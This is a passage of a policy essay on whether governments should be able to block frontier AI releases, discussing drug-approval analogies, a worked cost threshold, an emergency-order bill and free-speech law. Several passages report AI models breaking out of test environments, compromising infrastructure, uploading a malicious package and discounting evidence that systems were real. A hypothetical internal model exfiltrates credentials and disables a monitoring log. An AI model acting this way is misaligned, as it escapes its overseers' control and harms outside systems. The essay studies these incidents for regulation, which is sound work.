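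That was a fair criticism of the evidence on biology in 2023, but it does not apply to the hacking evidence because, unlike an encyclopedia, a model can search a browser for unknown flaws. On biology, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help a novice. This precaution did not prove that the danger was real. Governments can control both materials and models. Anthropic's framework calls for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which would help against every model, including foreign ones.

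Some harms, such as an epidemic, would continue after the developer switched off the model. In *An FDA for AI?*, a Harvard study of whether drug-style approval suits frontier models, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) see this as a problem for regulating by trial and error, because a society may find it hard to escape the worst outcomes once they occur.

An opponent can argue that a power of recall should be enough, because a developer can cut off access to a hosted model within hours. But a recall comes too late if someone has already obtained what they wanted. Amodei writes in a footnote that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. The argument from lasting harm supports blocking a release most clearly when the danger is biological or the developer plans to publish the weights. Recall is much more effective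 for a hosted model that is dangerous mainly because it finds software flaws, since defenders can repair them.

### Whether developers would release anyway

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He said both companies were more focused on beating their rivals than on safety, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* quotes him as saying that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race" with other developers. In his account, they think they have to build the technology themselves because they do not trust anyone else to do it responsibly.

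The remarks by Coxon, who left in protest, are evidence about motives. There is also evidence of restraint, since Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026 although no law required it to. Companies also have their own reasons to avoid a disaster, because they would lose customers and face lawsuits.

But restraint works only if every company exercises it. If six developers each had a dangerous model and each independently had a 90% chance of holding it back, the chance that at least one would release would be about 47%. A developer that holds back also loses business to those that release. Anthropic's policy allows it to justify going ahead partly on the grounds that competitors' models pose similar dangers.

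AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that large technology companies often budget for fines. Drug companies have a stronger reason to obey the law, since they cannot sell a drug without approval. The approval requirement also produces knowledge. Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised the project, has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

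Amodei used to favor transparency without a government power to block releases. He still thinks that was the right policy in 2023 and 2024, when lawmakers did not know what form the risks would take and might have imposed pointless requirements. Some critics think it is still the right policy. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 follow-up to a critique of licensing by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, recommends voluntary testing, shared standards and quick responses to specific threats.

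The best reply comes from the economist Steven Shavell, who pointed out in 1984 that penalties imposed after harm occurs deter a company only up to the value of what it owns. At the earlier figure of $13 trillion for a million deaths, a company worth $1 trillion could pay for less than a tenth of the harm, however high the maximum fine.

### How accurate a review has to be

Guha and colleagues doubt that regulators can write a standard for a product with no particular use. Crash tests imitate common accidents, but a general-purpose model has no typical use for a test to imitate. Amodei's proposal partly avoids this problem by limiting the power to block release to the four dangers in Anthropic's framework, which include biological weapons and loss of control. An official can test whether a model helps people make viruses without knowing the model's other uses. This approach works less well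 for loss of control, because nobody yet knows which accident a test should imitate.

Officials can also be wrong quite often and still do more good than harm. Let $p$ be the probability that a model would cause a catastrophe if released, $L$ the cost of the catastrophe, and $D$ the cost of blocking a model that would have been safe. Release has an expected cost of $pL$, and blocking has an expected cost of $(1-p)D$. Blocking is the better choice when

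$$pL > (1-p)D, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{D}{D+L}$$

With the invented values $D = 2$ and $L = 100$, the threshold is about 2%. Suppose officials start with $p = 1\%$, which is too low to justify blocking. They then run a review that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the review flags the model, the probability that it is dangerous rises to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 7.5\%$$

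If 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a review flags 8 of those and 99 of the 990 safe ones, a flagged model has about a 7.5% chance of being dangerous. That is well above the threshold for blocking release, so officials should block it. The block will probably turn out to have been a mistake, because about 92.5% of the flagged models would have done no harm.

The power to block release is still worth having on these numbers. Releasing all 1,000 models would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Blocking only the flagged models would reduce the loss to 398 units, with 200 from the two dangerous models the review missed and 198 from the 99 safe models it stopped. Blocking every model would cause a loss of 1,980 units.

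The answer changes with the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | Threshold for blocking | Chance of danger once flagged | Block a flagged model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 7.5% | Yes |
| Blocking a safe model costs 10 | 9.1% | 7.5% | No |
| Catastrophe costs 20 | 9.1% | 7.5% | No |
| Catastrophe costs 1,000 | 0.2% | 7.5% | Yes |
| Review wrongly flags 50% of safe models | 2.0% | 1.6% | No |
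| Review wrongly flags 1% of safe models | 2.0% | 45% | Yes |
| Review catches only 40% of dangerous models | 2.0% | 3.9% | Yes |
| Starting probability is 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.8% | No |

If a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, even a model that passes the review should not be released, because a pass lowers the probability of danger only to 0.22%, which is above the 0.20% threshold for release. Someone who assumes a loss that large has an argument against releasing any such model, and only a better review could answer it.

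When the review catches only 40% of dangerous models, blocking the ones it flags is still right. But total losses fall only from 1,000 to 798, and the public might feel safer than it should.

Nobody knows the real values. An agency could watch what similar models do after release elsewhere to estimate how often its review flags safe ones, but it could hardly measure how many catastrophic models it catches when it has never seen one. Politics would make this worse, because a company whose model was blocked could complain loudly that the model was safe, and would usually be right, while nobody could point to a catastrophe that a correct decision had prevented.

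### Knowledge, politics and large companies

Opponents often begin by arguing that officials know too little to judge whether a model should be released. Amodei concedes much of this, citing Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs. A model's benefits are especially hard to foresee, because customers discover many uses only after release. An agency may also lack the staff to assess the danger.

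The calculation is a partial answer, since officials need only a rough idea of the benefits. In the main example, the loss from blocking a safe model could rise from 2 to 8 without changing the decision. The developer may know the benefits better, but its judgment is not a reliable substitute because others would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

The objection that a government could misuse this power politically is harder to answer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in July 2026 that a government would probably use an AI version of drug approval to punish companies out of political favor. It thinks the risk of retaliation is particularly high for products that people use to express themselves. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, complained in May about the government's inconsistency, noting in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* that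 the National Security Agency was installing Anthropic's model on classified networks while the Pentagon was removing it from its own computers (Liccardo, 2026).

Opponents can cite the June order against Anthropic as evidence that officials will misuse such a power, while supporters can cite it as evidence that officials will improvise one if Congress does not provide it. Without a new law, the government would still have export controls but no published standard for using them. But unless Congress also restricted export controls, a new law might give an administration that wanted to punish a company a second way to do it.

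Large companies might welcome a licensing system that kept out competitors. In 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared AI executives who called for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that mandatory vetting would do little for security and would significantly harm competition.

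Guha and colleagues cite evidence from other industries. One study put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at about $1.1 billion, and another found that new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. They also cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health occupations.

The drug figure may not apply well to AI, because most of the cost of drug approval comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision, as Carpenter and Ezell point out. Tests of an AI model are likely to cost far less than clinical trials, at least relative to a leading developer's existing spending. Anthropic's framework would also exempt any company with no more than $500 million in annual AI revenue and $1 billion in research spending.

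Exempting small companies from review protects them but reduces safety somewhat. Guha and colleagues note that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a company's size may be a poor guide to what its model can do. Congress could include small developers and pay for their reviews, which would protect competition better than charging every company the same fee. Small developers would still have to wait for a decision, and a delay is harder on a start-up with one product.

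### Defensive uses, medical uses and models from elsewhere

Blocking a model's release keeps people from benefiting from it. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* lists uses that might be delayed, such as reading medical scans and finding software flaws before criminals do. Many models last only 10 to 15 months before newer ones replace them, so a long review could take up most of a model's useful life.

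The government could give defenders early access to a model while holding back its general release, which is reasonable even according to this critique. Early access would help hospitals and banks with their own security teams more than small organizations that buy whatever products are available.

How much a delay reduces medical benefits depends on how the model is used. Amodei estimates that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, so waiting 30 days for a model that helps design drugs adds about 1% to that time. He worries more that drug regulators will move too slowly on AI-designed treatments than that they will miss risks. But the 1% figure doesn't apply to a patient whose rare disease a chatbot could identify today, and such uses belong in $D$.

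A second review would reduce the number of safe models that stay blocked. In the main example, an independent review of the same quality would cut that number from 99 to about 10. It would also release about 1.6 more dangerous models, so total losses would fall only slightly, from 398 to about 380, before counting the extra delay. The main gain would be fairness to developers, but this gain would be smaller in practice because two reviews often make the same mistakes.

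Foreign models are a separate problem. According to R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, Senator Ted Cruz has argued that Europe's "heavy-handed prior approval regulatory approach" ruined innovation there, and that Chinese dominance in AI would be "profoundly bad" for the United States and the world. However, Stan reported that by September 2026 Cruz was among those negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. Guha and colleagues also expect foreign developers to evade licensing, because domestic demand would give them a reason to supply models without a licence.

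If a similar model would appear elsewhere anyway, blocking one release removes only part of the danger. Let $c$ be the fraction it removes. The threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{D}{D+cL}$$

In the main example, blocking a flagged model remains worthwhile if $c$ is above about a quarter. If a foreign company published an equally dangerous model a week later, $c$ might be close to zero. A six-month delay would be more useful because defenders could repair software in that time, though they could not develop a new vaccine and produce it for everyone.

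Strict national rules do not always drive companies to countries with weaker ones. European countries once demanded less evidence for new drugs than the United States did, but Carpenter and Ezell report that Europe moved toward the American standard. They still think international agreement would matter far more for AI than for medicines, because harm from AI could spread across borders.

### What drug approval shows

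In May 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested that developers might release future models only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug," according to Encode, an AI policy group. The Hoover Institution reports that the president withdrew an ambitious draft order and later signed a weaker one. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* cites an earlier poll, from January 2022, in which 52% supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance.

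The strongest evidence against the FDA concerns drugs that reached patients late. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of the heart drug propranolol, a beta blocker. The FDA approved it three years after Europe did and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure and chest pain. The critique says experts believe that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths each year.

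In the *Cato Journal* in 1985, Dale Gieringer estimated that American delays in approving drugs caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade, while the extra caution prevented perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. The first range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on which drugs one counts and how many patients would have taken them.

Philipson and colleagues (2008) used better data to study the effects of a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. They estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. The agency kept its veto throughout, so some of the deaths from delay were due to too few staff. An AI agency could avoid the same mistake by hiring enough people before its power to block releases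 took effect.

Faster reviews also carry risks. Guha and colleagues report that the median drug review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and that the median for standard applications was 10.1 months in 2018. They add that reviews may have become faster partly because regulators accepted weaker evidence. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

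The FDA's best-known success is keeping thalidomide off the US market. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer, kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence and never approved the drug. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe defects after their mothers took it, but only about 17 of them were in the United States, where the company had distributed samples. The FDA failed to block the painkiller Vioxx, which it approved in 1999 and the manufacturer withdrew in 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

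These figures are more informative about $D$ than about $L$. Even with Vioxx, doctors could detect the harm and stop it by ending the drug's sale. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated that the usual statistical standard for drug trials is too strict for some deadly cancers, where patients lose more from delay, and too lenient for some milder conditions. The same reasoning supports asking for stronger evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights.

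Carpenter and Ezell examine whether the approval system would work for AI. They define it as mandatory testing combined with a veto, and argue that each strengthens the other. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator demands stronger evidence than they would on their own. Companies also have a reason to behave well because they will need approval for their next product.

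The system depends on conditions that medicine largely meets. A molecule is an identifiable product, for example, whereas customers can change an AI model by retraining it or adding tools. Toxicologists know that many drugs damage the liver and can measure how often this happens, but no comparable statistics exist for AI catastrophes. Regulators also know which companies are testing which drugs. An AI developer could more easily hide a model, although large training runs need data centers whose owners might notice.

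Carpenter and Ezell consider the most serious obstacles to requiring approval to be the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and limits on development, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they do not conclude that approval is impossible. The federal law of 1906 let officials inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but it gave them no veto over most new ones. Congress required review before sale in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as testing methods improved. On this view, reporting rules and incident databases are useful partly because a later regulator could learn from them what to test for.

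That history is reassuring if a regulator has several decades to learn. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most catastrophic risks may call for stricter rules from the start. Their evidence therefore better supports a narrow power to block release over dangers that testers already know how to measure than a general licensing requirement for every frontier model.

### When the danger comes before release

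A power to block release may come too late, because a model can cause harm during internal testing, without any customer misusing it. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing an internal evaluation, and that they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI later strengthened its containment and monitoring.

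Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They discounted evidence that the systems were real, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the behavior misaligned.

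Early versions of a model can behave worse than the one released to customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involving Mythos Preview occurred with earlier internal versions. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but the most worrying behavior appeared only afterwards, when staff were using the model under monitoring. A longer review might have caught some of this behavior, but some of it emerged during long tasks on a network, which testers found hard to reproduce.

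Carpenter and Ezell write that a failed drug usually goes unused, whereas someone could steal an unreleased model or put it to dangerous use. Partly because of this risk, Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that governments might need to license the development of some frontier models as well as their wide deployment.

This objection is strong, but it applies to some of the four dangers in Amodei's proposal more than others. Someone who wants help with a virus or a cyberattack usually needs access to a model, so blocking release keeps it from most potential attackers. Loss of control and automated research can begin inside the company, where blocking release would do little. In the calculation, $c$ is high for viruses and cyberattacks and may be low for the other two dangers.

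Anthropic's framework does not make clear whether a ban on deployment would also cover a developer's internal use of a model. Its risk reports would cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones, and its assessments would consider internal risks as appropriate. But the remedies refer to prohibiting "deployment" and restricting access to deployed models, without explicitly mentioning internal use. An agency could argue that the ban covers internal use too, because the framework elsewhere refers to models that a developer "deploys internally." A company facing such an order would probably argue the opposite, and Congress could settle the question by defining "deployment."

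If the power extended to all development, an agency that had to approve every experiment could delay the safety work it wants, because researchers need to run dangerous models to find out what is wrong with them. A narrower rule could control the conditions of internal use, such as which models may run unattended, what they can access and who can stop them. In Anthropic's four incidents, an inspector who checked the network connection might have prevented the harm without deciding whether the model was fit for release.

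## Limits on a power to block

An official with the power to block a dangerous model within hours could use it just as quickly on a harmless one, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety. Legislators who want to grant the power therefore attach conditions to it. Each condition prevents some abuse or mistake, but most also make it harder to act on a real danger.

### What each limit prevents and what it costs

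A high trigger, such as a threat of more than 50 deaths, keeps officials from using an emergency power over ordinary fraud or a chatbot's embarrassing answers. It also rules out action on smaller dangers and on those whose size nobody can estimate yet. A closed list of risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, stops an administration from blocking a model because it dislikes the model's political answers. But legislators can list only the dangers they have thought of, and adding another takes a new law.

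If the government bears the burden of proof, developers don't have to prove that nothing will go wrong. But early evidence about a new model is usually thin, so this rule favors release when officials know least. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring less evidence to block a release briefly than to block it for longer, much as police need less evidence to arrest someone than prosecutors need to convict.

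Written reasons for blocking a release take little time and make every later challenge easier, because a judge can compare the order with the evidence behind it. The main risk is that they reveal the weakness to attackers, which officials can handle with redactions. Giving the developer a chance to fix the problem first prevents a shutdown over a fault that could be repaired in a day. However, advance notice is dangerous if the developer might respond by rushing the release.

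Without an expiry date, a temporary order can last for years because no official wants to be responsible for lifting it. But when a danger persists, an expiry date forces staff to prove the same case repeatedly, and a missed deadline could put a dangerous model back on sale.

Court approval is the best protection against a politically motivated order, since a federal judge doesn't work for the official who wants the order, but getting approval takes time. American safety law requires it in some cases and not in others. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger in a factory cannot close it, and the Labor Department has to ask a federal court for an order. A federal mine inspector can order miners out immediately, and the operator can challenge the order afterwards. The mining rule suits dangers that could kill people before a judge can rule.

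An equal treatment rule would require officials to act the same way toward models with the same abilities. It would have addressed Anthropic's main complaint about the June order, which was that officials left comparable models on sale. But officials could not act quickly if they had to test every competitor's model first. A law could let the first order take effect and give officials a few weeks to extend it to similar models or explain why they haven't.

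Reports to Congress let people outside the executive branch notice a pattern, such as blocking orders that always apply to the same company. The reports cause almost no delay, but committees led by the president's party may not examine them closely.

### The emergency power in the July FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives contains most of these limits, but it has no rule on equal treatment and does not require a court's approval in advance. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," including a model that no customer has used.

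The bill's definition of catastrophic risk combines the usual thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage with a closed list. In the incident that causes the harm, the model must do one of three things:

- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
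- evade the control of its developer or user

The list omits automated research, which Anthropic's framework includes. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, and lawful activity by the federal government is exempt.

The Secretary can limit an order to particular users, uses or ways of accessing the model, or have it apply only while a named safeguard is missing, rather than shut the model down completely. In June, for example, officials with this power could have suspended Fable 5's work on software flaws until Anthropic repaired the filter, while keeping its other functions available to users of all nationalities.

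Every order has to describe the conduct that creates the risk, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must explain how. The Secretary has to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice. If the Secretary has published methods for judging the risk, staff must apply them before the Secretary makes the formal finding, which gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any.

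The process starts with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless it has already lapsed or a final order has replaced it |
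| 135 | Latest date on which a first final order can lapse |

A provisional order requires only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. The Secretary must first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger is too imminent for these steps, the Secretary can act immediately but must explain why in writing and promptly offer the chance to fix the problem afterwards. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

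At the hearing, the developer gets all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase. Federal agencies use it when they suspend a company from new contracts, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If judges applied that meaning here, the Secretary could win without showing that a disaster was likely. The Secretary can also pick the hearing officer.

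The deadlines prevent the department from blocking a model just by being slow. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is still in force, and only after deciding any request for a hearing. If the developer requests a hearing on day 10, the department has until day 40 to decide and then five days to issue the final order. If it misses day 45, the provisional order ends and the Secretary cannot issue another without new facts. However, a staffing problem could make the department miss a deadline and allow the release of a dangerous model.

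A final order needs a full written finding and lasts at most 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. One final order and three renewals could keep a model off the market for 360 days. The developer can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order once the danger has passed.

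Disobeying an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is about 7% of daily revenue, so the criminal penalty for willful violations, up to ten years in prison, is probably the stronger deterrent. Renaming the model would not avoid the order, which also covers modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

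### When a court can look at the order

Only the federal district court in Washington, DC, can hear a challenge to an order, and its ruling can be appealed to the DC Circuit. The court has to set a schedule within ten days, and the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn a final order that is "arbitrary, capricious," an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, the judge reviews whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable, and may have to uphold it even if they would have decided differently.

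The weakest part of section 8 concerns provisional orders. No court can review one until the Secretary issues a final order, except on a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A provisional order can last up to 45 days, longer than the June restrictions on Fable 5, which lasted 19. An administration could therefore take a model off the market and let the order lapse without a judge ever examining the evidence.

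The government also might not tell the public about a provisional order that lapses, because the Secretary has to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. The four committees would know about it, and the developer could speak publicly about it. Letting developers sue over a provisional order after it has lapsed would close most of this gap without slowing the Secretary.

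### The rule against using other powers

Under section 8, no federal official, including the president, may use any other means to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an action that broke this rule. The rule is plainly meant to prevent another improvised order like the one in June, but it has two large gaps.

The rule applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reason. An official who thought a danger was serious but not imminent could still use export controls, which involve no hearing, 45-day limit or duty to tell Congress. The limits on emergency orders would therefore be easier to avoid when the case for an emergency was weaker. A letter as vague as the one Anthropic says it received in June might well fall outside the rule.

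It also protects only *frontier models*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less computation than the bill's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. If Kaplan counts operations as the bill does, the Secretary could not issue a section 8 order against those models, however dangerous they were. But officials could still restrict them under older, vaguer powers.

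A better rule would bar the government from using export controls to stop a domestic release on any safety ground, or at least require the same written reasons and hearing. Congress would have to draft it carefully, because the government has legitimate reasons, unrelated to an emergency, to keep some models from foreign adversaries.

### The objections to section 8 and the revised bill

ARI, the advocacy group that published the September letter to Senate leaders, objects that the July bill lets developers make the first decision to release a risky model, but credits it with letting the government halt deployment afterwards. The limits in section 8 make sense for an emergency power, but a power limited in this way is a poor substitute for a review before release. The hypothetical company with a 1% chance of causing an epidemic could release its model, and the Secretary could intervene only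 by calling the danger imminent.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, points out that the government could learn of incidents it has no power to act on. Developers would have to report four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require no harm: theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. An escape from a test environment would probably count, even if nobody was hurt. But the Secretary could act only on a threat of mass harm, so officials might receive a series of worrying reports about one model and have no power to restrict it under section 8.

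Representative Trahan's revised bill keeps a power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. The clearest change is that the revised bill does not override stronger state laws. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary of that bill, from Trahan's office, named the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what it targeted.

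This also affects the emergency power, because the rule against using other powers binds only federal officials. A state that thought section 8 too weak could add its own grounds for stopping a model. That would give the public more protection, but it would also mean that either government could stop a developer's model. Hashim and colleagues do not discuss whether the 45-day and 90-day limits, or the rule against using other powers, survived the revision.

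### Anthropic's safeguards in June and its draft bill in October

In its June framework, Anthropic lists several safeguards that legislators could combine. The strongest would let the agency seek a remedy only by suing the developer. If a catastrophe were imminent, the law could speed up the lawsuit or permit provisional measures that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. Anthropic does not say how long that period should be.

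Unlike section 8, Anthropic's option requires the government to persuade a court, and a provisional measure ends if the government fails to do so in time. Under the July bill, a final order stands unless the developer persuades a court to overturn it. Anthropic's option protects developers better, but a dangerous model could return to the market by default if a judge needed four months to understand the evidence.

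Anthropic also wants the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and it wants an expedited court process for developers to challenge remedies. Another option would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. All of these limits would benefit Anthropic as a regulated company, though after June it also had a concrete reason to ask for them.

In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Under the draft, a judge could halt a model only for an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The June framework was much broader. It would let an agency seek a ban when a developer had failed to publish its reports, or when an evaluator had found a "significant risk", with no suggestion that the risk had to be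 imminent.

Critics say the October trigger is too narrow. For example, the hypothetical company called the risk high, but an epidemic that might begin within the next year is hard to call imminent, so a judge would probably have to let the release go ahead. In its June framework, Anthropic makes a general case for restraint, suggesting that lawmakers could start with a lighter approach and revisit it as models improve.

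That answer works if there is time to revisit the law before a model causes a disaster, but Congress had passed nothing six months after the framework appeared. The criticism would be much weaker if the October trigger applied only to emergencies and a separate law set the conditions for ordinary releases. If the trigger were the only power to stop a model, it would not cover most of the cases for which Amodei wants such a power.

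### Three tests of the word "imminent"

Section 8 defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk." Read literally, this definition covers a present risk of harm that would come later. For example, a model that could help someone start an epidemic next year creates a risk today. On this reading, "imminent" adds little, because almost any serious risk from a model already in use is a present one.

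A developer would argue that Congress must have meant something by the word "imminent", and that the harm itself has to be close. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case under the federal hazardous waste law, the Supreme Court explained that the threat must exist now, although people may not feel its effects until later. That supports the broad reading, but a judge might read a statute about emergency orders more strictly than one about polluted soil.

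In the first hypothetical case, a model could guide a small group through building a biological weapon over a year. The Secretary can act at once under the broad reading, but under the narrow one the danger might not become imminent until the group had nearly finished, when it might no longer need the model.

In the second case, a company will publish a model's weights tomorrow, and experts believe people could easily retrain the model to help with such weapons. Any deaths may be a year or more away, so the narrow reading again favors waiting. But an order served today would keep the weights private, while one served next week would achieve very little. The word "impending" supports the government's case here, because publication, which creates the lasting risk, is only a day away.

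The third case involves a model that a company uses only internally. The model has twice copied its login details to an outside server and once switched off a monitoring log. Under either reading, any danger is already present. Its size is hard to prove, because those three events don't show that the model would contribute to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Officials who waited for that proof might get it only after the model had escaped.

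The three cases suggest a better definition, based on how long an order would remain useful. Let $T$ be the number of days until an order could no longer prevent the harm, and $R$ the number of days the ordinary procedure takes. An emergency exists when

$$T < R$$

Federal mining law similarly defines an imminent danger as one that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before the mine operator can correct it.

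Suppose the group in the first case needs the model for only the first 60 days. Then $T$ is 60 days, even though the attack is a year away. The agency would need an emergency order if it otherwise had to win a lawsuit that took 90 days, but not if it could hold a proper hearing in 30. In the second case $T$ is one day, so almost any procedure other than an emergency order would be too slow. In the third, nobody knows $T$, which is a reason to choose a measure that does little harm if the alarm is false.

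Section 8 would allow the Secretary to take such a measure by cutting off the model's internet access while letting researchers keep studying it. But the bill requires the same evidence for that as for a complete shutdown. Requiring less evidence for mild and brief restrictions would make the power much more useful in the third case, with little burden on the developer.

Some of the limits could therefore prevent timely action. The narrow reading of "imminent" would prevent it in the first two cases, and the threshold of mass harm would prevent it in the third. Advance notice would be a mistake in the second case, though section 8 lets the Secretary skip it. A lawsuit would also come too late in that case unless provisional measures were available. Written reasons, later hearings, expiry dates and reports to Congress would not delay the first order in any of the three cases.

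### Whether a model is speech

A developer challenging an order would probably invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech. American courts first considered whether software is speech in disputes about encryption. In the 1990s, the government treated strong encryption programs much like weapons and required a license to export them or, in practice, to post them online.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be protected expression, and found the government's licensing rules unconstitutional. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. The opinion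 is influential but, because it was withdrawn, not binding.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) has more legal force. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The appeals court for that region held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that code also performs functions, which the government may have good reasons to regulate. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order addressed the program's function rather than its ideas.

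Those decisions establish that source code can be speech and that governments may still regulate its effects. Model weights are a harder case because they consist of billions of numbers that no person wrote and nobody can read as an argument. But researchers exchange weights to study them, much as programmers exchange code. No court appears to have decided whether publishing weights is speech.

Access to a hosted model looks more like a service, since the developer publishes nothing and users only receive answers. The developer could argue that those answers are speech, or that users have a right to receive them. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot's output was speech.

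The strength of the constitutional objection also depends on why officials issue an order. The objection is likely to be strongest when they block a model for giving weapons advice, such as how to make a virus, because they are objecting to information, and courts are most suspicious of restrictions based on content. It is likely to be weakest when the concern is loss of control, such as a model breaking into computers on its own, because officials are then objecting to conduct.

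### Prior restraint and *Freedman v. Maryland*

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

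The presumption can be overcome. In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information. The case is the closest precedent for stopping the release of dangerous technical knowledge, but it is a single trial court's decision that no higher court reviewed. It also shows that a restraint can achieve little once the same material is available elsewhere.

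In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required cinemas to get a censor's approval before showing a film. It held that a censorship system needs procedural safeguards. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is not protected by the First Amendment. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the court must decide promptly.

If *Freedman* applies to frontier models, section 8 is vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. The government can keep a model off the market without going to court, and the developer has to bring the case. A provisional order can last 45 days with no judge involved, and the reviewing court then asks only whether the Secretary acted reasonably. In a 1971 case about imported photographs, the Supreme Court accepted some delay, but it required customs officials to start court proceedings within 14 days and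 finish them within 60 more.

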